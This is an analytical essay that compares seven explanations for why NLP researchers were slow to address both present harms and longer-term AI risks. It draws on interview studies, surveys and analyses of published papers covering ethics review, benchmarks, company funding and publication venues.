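Researchers who thought that language models had stalled had a reason to put off work on longer-term risks. But NLP researchers were also slow to address harms that anyone could observe. Police officers were using machine translation with drivers before 2020, when an ACL conference first cited a code of ethics in its call for papers. Researchers responded to longer-term risks even later, although safety research has since grown quickly.

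Seven explanations could account for parts of this history, and several may be right. Most of the relevant studies describe how researchers work and were not designed to test these explanations.

### Exemption from ethics review

Universities review research on human subjects before it starts, and in the United States a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) does the review. Hovy and Spruit noted that NLP research rarely involved human subjects directly. A researcher who downloads a million public posts usually doesn't have to apply for review, so nobody checks the project for possible harms.

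Two studies of NLP researchers show how the rule works. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers and followed an IRB's recommendations on keeping them anonymous. Abdalla and colleagues collected the CVs of hundreds of researchers without IRB review, because the information was public. They still had to contact everyone, since European data protection law gave people the right to know about the file and to withdraw, and nine people withdrew.

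An IRB would have been of limited help, though. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 20 computer scientists about the side effects of their work, points out that American rules bar these boards from considering a study's effects on society. A board could have asked whether readers might identify the author of a tweet, but not whether a moderation filter would silence speakers of a dialect. Several interviewees didn't realise this, including one who said, "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?" Approval may therefore have reassured people about dangers that nobody had checked.

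If the lack of review were the main cause, researchers who regularly study people should have been better at anticipating harm. But none of the 20 interviewees routinely considered side effects in advance, even though they included specialists in accessibility and in how people use computers. The exemption from review probably helps explain careless handling of data and annotators. It is a poor explanation for neglecting the effects of systems in use, and a worse one for neglecting longer-term risks.

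### Past disappointments

Someone who remembers the AI winters may distrust any claim that machines will soon transform or threaten the world.

The people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed described a cycle that repeats every few years, in which a new method works, researchers rush to apply it to every task, and the easy gains run out. A researcher who has watched several of these cycles could reasonably expect language models to level off too. Some interviewees saw larger models as part of the same pattern, while a minority thought this time was different because scale had produced new abilities instead of diminishing returns.

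Such wariness would explain underclaiming, a slow response to longer-term risks, and the growth of interest after ChatGPT, when progress became hard to dismiss. But it is no reason to ignore present harms, because a researcher can check whether a transcription system works for Black speakers without believing any grand claim.

There is little evidence that memories of past failures slowed NLP's response. The interviews were about how the field changes, and they don't show that such memories made anyone neglect a risk. Even before ChatGPT, most respondents to the Metasurvey thought that large models were significant steps towards AGI. Funding collapsed in the rest of AI too, so the collapses can't easily explain why NLP in particular would be slow. A survey could test the explanation by comparing researchers who started before neural networks came back into favour, around 2011, with younger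 colleagues in the same subfields. If disappointment matters, the older group should be more sceptical of longer-term risks but no less concerned about biased filters.

### Benchmarks and peer review

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems by their scores. The older researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that NLP once managed without benchmarks. The community was small, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, supplied "patient money" without asking for particular results. People admired systems that did something no machine had done before. In the 1990s, the field grew and shared datasets made scores comparable. One interviewee recalled that DARPA, under a director appointed in 2001, wanted to see the numbers every year.

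By the time of the interviews, held from November 2022 to May 2023, many interviewees thought the pursuit of higher scores had come to dominate research. One said that a typical paper's immediate goal had to be "to get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". Some also complained that inexperienced peer reviewers favoured small improvements to the dominant method.

The cycles that interviewees described also delay the response, because work on a method's flaws, including bias, becomes prominent only after the rush to apply the method has slowed. By then, companies may have put the method into products. The lag that Bowman found in a small sample of analysis papers fits this account.

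Other interviewees defended benchmarks, saying they had brought researchers together and exposed elegant methods that didn't work. The sample also leaned heavily towards North America, and everyone in it had published at least three papers, so it left out people who had given up on the field early.

Published papers support the complaint about incentives. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, drawn from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which qualities each paper presented as desirable and whether it mentioned a social need or a possible harm.

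| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Made no mention of a social need | 68% |
| Rigorously connected the work to a social need | 4% |
| Made no mention of possible harm | 98% |

Only one of the highly cited machine-learning papers discussed possible harm, and one more mentioned it. Independent readers of the same papers largely agreed on this, so misreading is unlikely to explain the result. However, the papers were not a sample of NLP research. They were also published before one of the conferences required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work, a rule since replaced by a checklist. Authors who didn't write about harm may still have thought about it, but the omission suggests that they could succeed without discussing it.

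### Social problems outside ACL venues

If ACL conferences put people off writing about social problems, the same authors would be expected to write about them more often elsewhere. LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL*, looked at 309,208 papers that use NLP. They counted a paper as the work of an ACL author if at least one of its authors had published three or more papers at ACL venues. They used a program to classify each paper by whether it addressed "social good", meaning one of the United Nations' 17 development goals, such as health or education.

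Papers by ACL authors were roughly three times as likely to address social good when they appeared outside the ACL Anthology. The program that classified the papers made many mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. Of 200 outside papers that people also checked by hand, the program counted 69 as social good and the human readers counted 74.

ACL's own habits are probably not the main reason for the gap. At 161 other computer science venues, only 10% of ACL authors' papers addressed social good, about the same share as at ACL. The share differs much more between disciplines. More than half of all NLP papers in health and social science venues addressed social good. A researcher who builds a tool for finding cancer in medical notes has good reason to publish it where doctors will read it.

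Prestige may matter too. Papers on social good tended to appear in venues with a markedly lower h5-index, a measure of how often a venue's papers are cited, in engineering and computer science, but a higher one in the social sciences. LeFevre and colleagues also suggest that researchers may wrongly think their colleagues look down on such work. Respondents to the Metasurvey greatly underestimated how much others in the field valued interdisciplinary research.

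The study can't separate these reasons, and some of the papers may have gone elsewhere because ACL reviewers rejected them. Social good is also different from ethics, since a program that detects depression counts as health research even if it violates patients' privacy. The result is good evidence that NLP researchers do more for society than their ACL papers suggest, but it doesn't show that they examine harm more carefully in work published elsewhere.

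Rewarding measurable results would slow work on both present harms and longer-term risks, and this explanation fits what happened after 2022. Once chatbots were widespread, researchers could report, for example, that a new defence cut successful jailbreaks from 40% to 10%. Reviewers like such results, but researchers have no similar score for mass unemployment.

### Company influence

Most respondents to the Metasurvey thought private firms had too much influence on NLP. Firms could slow work on harms by funding research on other topics, discouraging criticism of their products, or deciding which models researchers can study.

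Abdalla and colleagues searched 78,187 papers for company names and found that companies' research tended to follow their business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, published heavily on machine translation, for example, and Salesforce on dialogue systems. The researchers also traced funding through 681 CVs and found that it varied by region. Among faculty with information online, 72% in the United States and 69% in China had received company money, compared with 38% in Europe.

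Their study measures how common company ties are, but not whether those ties changed anyone's research. Researchers could use the regional gap to test this by matching the ethics statements in the EthiCon corpus to their authors' funding and comparing the harms named in each. If company money discourages criticism, authors without it should name more harms, including within the same country and subfield. Comparing Europe with America wouldn't be enough on its own, because they also differ in their laws and academic traditions.

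The timing suggests that companies didn't cause the neglect, though they may have prolonged it. In the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with a company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. But only two of the 100 papers mentioned harm at all, so mentions must have been nearly as rare in the earlier papers as in the later ones. NLP researchers also developed their field's ethics rules between 2020 and 2022, as the share of papers with a company author was reaching its peak.

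Other funders can have the same effect. One researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed had worked on a project that made it easier for America's National Security Agency to spy on people, and said "that is kind of why they were funding us".

A company can also steer research without meaning to. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of papers in the Anthology in 2021 cited BERT, Google's language model. Their interviewees said that researchers do what the available software makes easy. If a company offers a model only through a website, outsiders can test its answers but can't inspect its training data. They may then study rude replies, which are easy to collect, and neglect the question of whose writing the company used.

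After 2022, companies had commercial reasons to want some safety research, because a chatbot that insults customers or explains how to make a weapon is a bad product. They had less reason to want studies of whether chatbots put people out of work. Company influence could therefore have sped up the first kind of research and held back the second, though nobody has shown this for NLP. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* inspired a similar study of other areas of computing, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), but that study leaves the connection between values and funding for later work.

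### Separate communities

People who worried about advanced AI mostly met outside NLP and had their own donors and forums, so they had little need to persuade ACL's reviewers. An NLP researcher could go years without coming across their arguments.

This would explain a late response to longer-term risks but not to biased filters, which NLP researchers could find in their own systems. It also fits the lack of contact that Bowman observed in 2021. But the separation could be a result of the field's indifference as well as a cause of it. If NLP reviewers had no interest in loss of control, anyone who studied it would have taken their work elsewhere.

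The boundary between the fields has since become less clear. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, traced where 4,181 established NLP authors published. Until 2020, ACL venues typically published 76% to 80% of the papers these authors placed each year in the NLP, machine-learning and general AI venues he tracked. By 2025, that share had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine-learning venues had risen from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. New authors have moved in the same direction.

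Citations may be part of the attraction of machine-learning venues. NLP papers published there got about 75% more citations than the most similar ACL papers from the same year, though Jurgens doesn't claim that the venue caused the difference.

The move to machine-learning conferences makes recent counts of ACL papers harder to interpret. An NLP researcher who studies jailbreaks may now send the paper to one of these conferences, so it wouldn't appear in the Anthology. Jurgens did not count safety papers separately, so the size of this effect is unknown. The move can't explain the field's earlier record, because established authors were still sending most of their work to ACL venues in 2020.

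### Foresight and responsibility

Engineers can measure a translation system's accuracy today, but they can only guess how governments will use it in five years. Researchers may also think such questions are for others to answer, such as the companies that sell the system or the politicians who regulate it.

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, four of whom worked on NLP, at ten North American universities for 30 to 45 minutes each. All 20 said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen unintended consequences from their own research. Yet none considered them as a regular part of a project. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

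One doctoral student in NLP put a prototype online, expecting few people to try it. Members of the public fed it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The student spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually published a disclaimer. Many interviewees had also reacted to problems only after they appeared.

Researchers gave several reasons for not considering the possible consequences of their work. Some thought it was too obscure to misuse. One NLP researcher said anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale probably wouldn't choose their model. Others believed that research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors to notice problems, while some professors assumed students had learned to do so in ethics courses, so each could think the other was checking.

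Many also lacked time because they felt they had to publish quickly, and none used the existing tools for brainstorming about possible effects. So this explanation overlaps with the one about incentives. If a department gave its researchers a good method for anticipating harm but still promoted them for how many papers they published, many would probably not use it.

Twenty interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, especially in NLP. Interviewees could also easily agree that consequences matter once the interviewer had raised the subject. What they admitted about their own work is more convincing because it made them look worse.

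### Deferred questions

Papers often end by suggesting future work, which authors can use to leave a difficult question to someone else. This would do less damage if others then answered the question. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues, 2026) collected 72,070 such suggestions from 23,113 papers and used a language model to judge whether a later paper had followed up each one at least partly.

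About half the suggestions had a follow-up, typically within two years, and 93% of the follow-ups came from people who hadn't written the original paper. The figure of half is rough, because two people who checked a sample often disagreed about what counted as a follow-up. Adjusting for the stricter checker's judgements lowers it to about 37%.

The study can't show whether researchers take up ethical questions, because it has no category for them. The closest themes had below-average follow-up rates, at 44.1% for suggestions on detecting bias across cultures and 37.3% for those on defending against attacks. But purely technical themes had low rates too, such as 37.8% for making software more efficient. Suggestions about newer subjects have also had less time to attract a follow-up. And a program grouped the suggestions loosely into themes, so the bias theme includes some with little ethical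 content.

Researchers followed up 65.8% of ideas for applying a system but only 44.7% of proposals to fix a limitation. This fits the view that researchers gain more from finding new uses than from fixing limitations, although limitations may also be harder to fix.

Boriceanu and colleagues have released their data, so someone could answer the question directly by manually picking out the suggestions about harm, matching each with a technical suggestion from the same year and subfield, and comparing how many of each kind had a real follow-up.

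### Priority for present harms

Some researchers knew the arguments about longer-term risks and decided that present harms mattered more. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors gave their reasons in public, and other researchers may have agreed. A large minority of Metasurvey respondents rejected AGI as a priority.

A preference for studying present harms can't explain why the field neglected those harms too. If most researchers had held that preference, they should have been quick to study them, yet Hovy and Spruit found almost nothing about ethics in the ACL Anthology in 2016.

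This explanation fits the years from about 2018 to 2022 better. NLP researchers were by then building ethics committees, and the people doing this work concentrated on privacy, bias and the treatment of annotators. They had little time and many visible problems, so the choice was defensible. But the Metasurvey didn't ask people why they rejected AGI as a priority. Some may have cared more about present harms, some may have thought AGI impossible, and others may have preferred to work on technical problems such as machine translation.

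Safety work has grown since 2022, but newcomers may have done much of it, and much of what counts as safety work is about present systems. The growth therefore doesn't show that these people changed their minds.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Explains slowness on present harms? | Explains slowness on longer-term risks? | Fits the growth of safety work after 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
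| Exemption from ethics review | Partly | Hardly | No |
| Past disappointments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmarks and peer review | Yes | Yes | Yes, for risks that researchers can score |
| Company influence | Partly | Partly | Yes, for risks that hurt products |
| Separate communities | No | Yes | Partly, as the fields mix |
| Lack of foresight and responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes, as effects became visible |
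| Priority for present harms | No | Yes | Only if much of the work concerns present systems |

Incentives and lack of foresight are the best-supported explanations. They cover both kinds of delay, and researchers described them in interviews about their own work. They also apply across computer science, so they explain why NLP was slow but don't show that it was slower than neighbouring fields.

Past disappointments and separate communities could still explain the extra delay on longer-term risks. Their timing is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The explanations are also hard to separate after 2022, because ChatGPT made progress visible, gave researchers a system to attack, created a market for safer products and brought public attention all at once. Under almost any explanation for the earlier delay, at least one of these changes could have ended it.

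### Habit and judgement

Researchers may be slow to work on a risk because they have weighed it and chosen to work on something else, or because no form, reviewer or colleague has prompted them to consider it. Both may leave the same gap in the literature, but an argument about the evidence could change a researcher's mind only in the first case. The second needs a routine that brings the risk to researchers' attention.

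The neglect of present harms looks mostly like habit. Do and colleagues found people who thought side effects were important but still didn't consider them. They compare this with the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 observation that people can be so intent on an immediate result that they overlook other consequences. A doctoral student with a deadline in three weeks can overlook side effects for the same reason.

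The delay on longer-term risks was more of a mixture of judgement and habit. Critics of the AGI agenda made a judgement, as did researchers who looked at the systems of 2019 and concluded that catastrophe was far off. Such a judgement can become a habit if nobody revisits it, as in the papers that kept citing outdated failures.

Existing surveys can't show how much of the delay was of each kind, because they cover what people believe and not how they chose their projects. A better survey would have NLP researchers report, for each of their last three projects, whether they had considered its longer-term effects before starting, what they had decided, and what evidence would have changed that decision. It should include dropped projects, since the Anthology doesn't record when a researcher abandons a dangerous idea.
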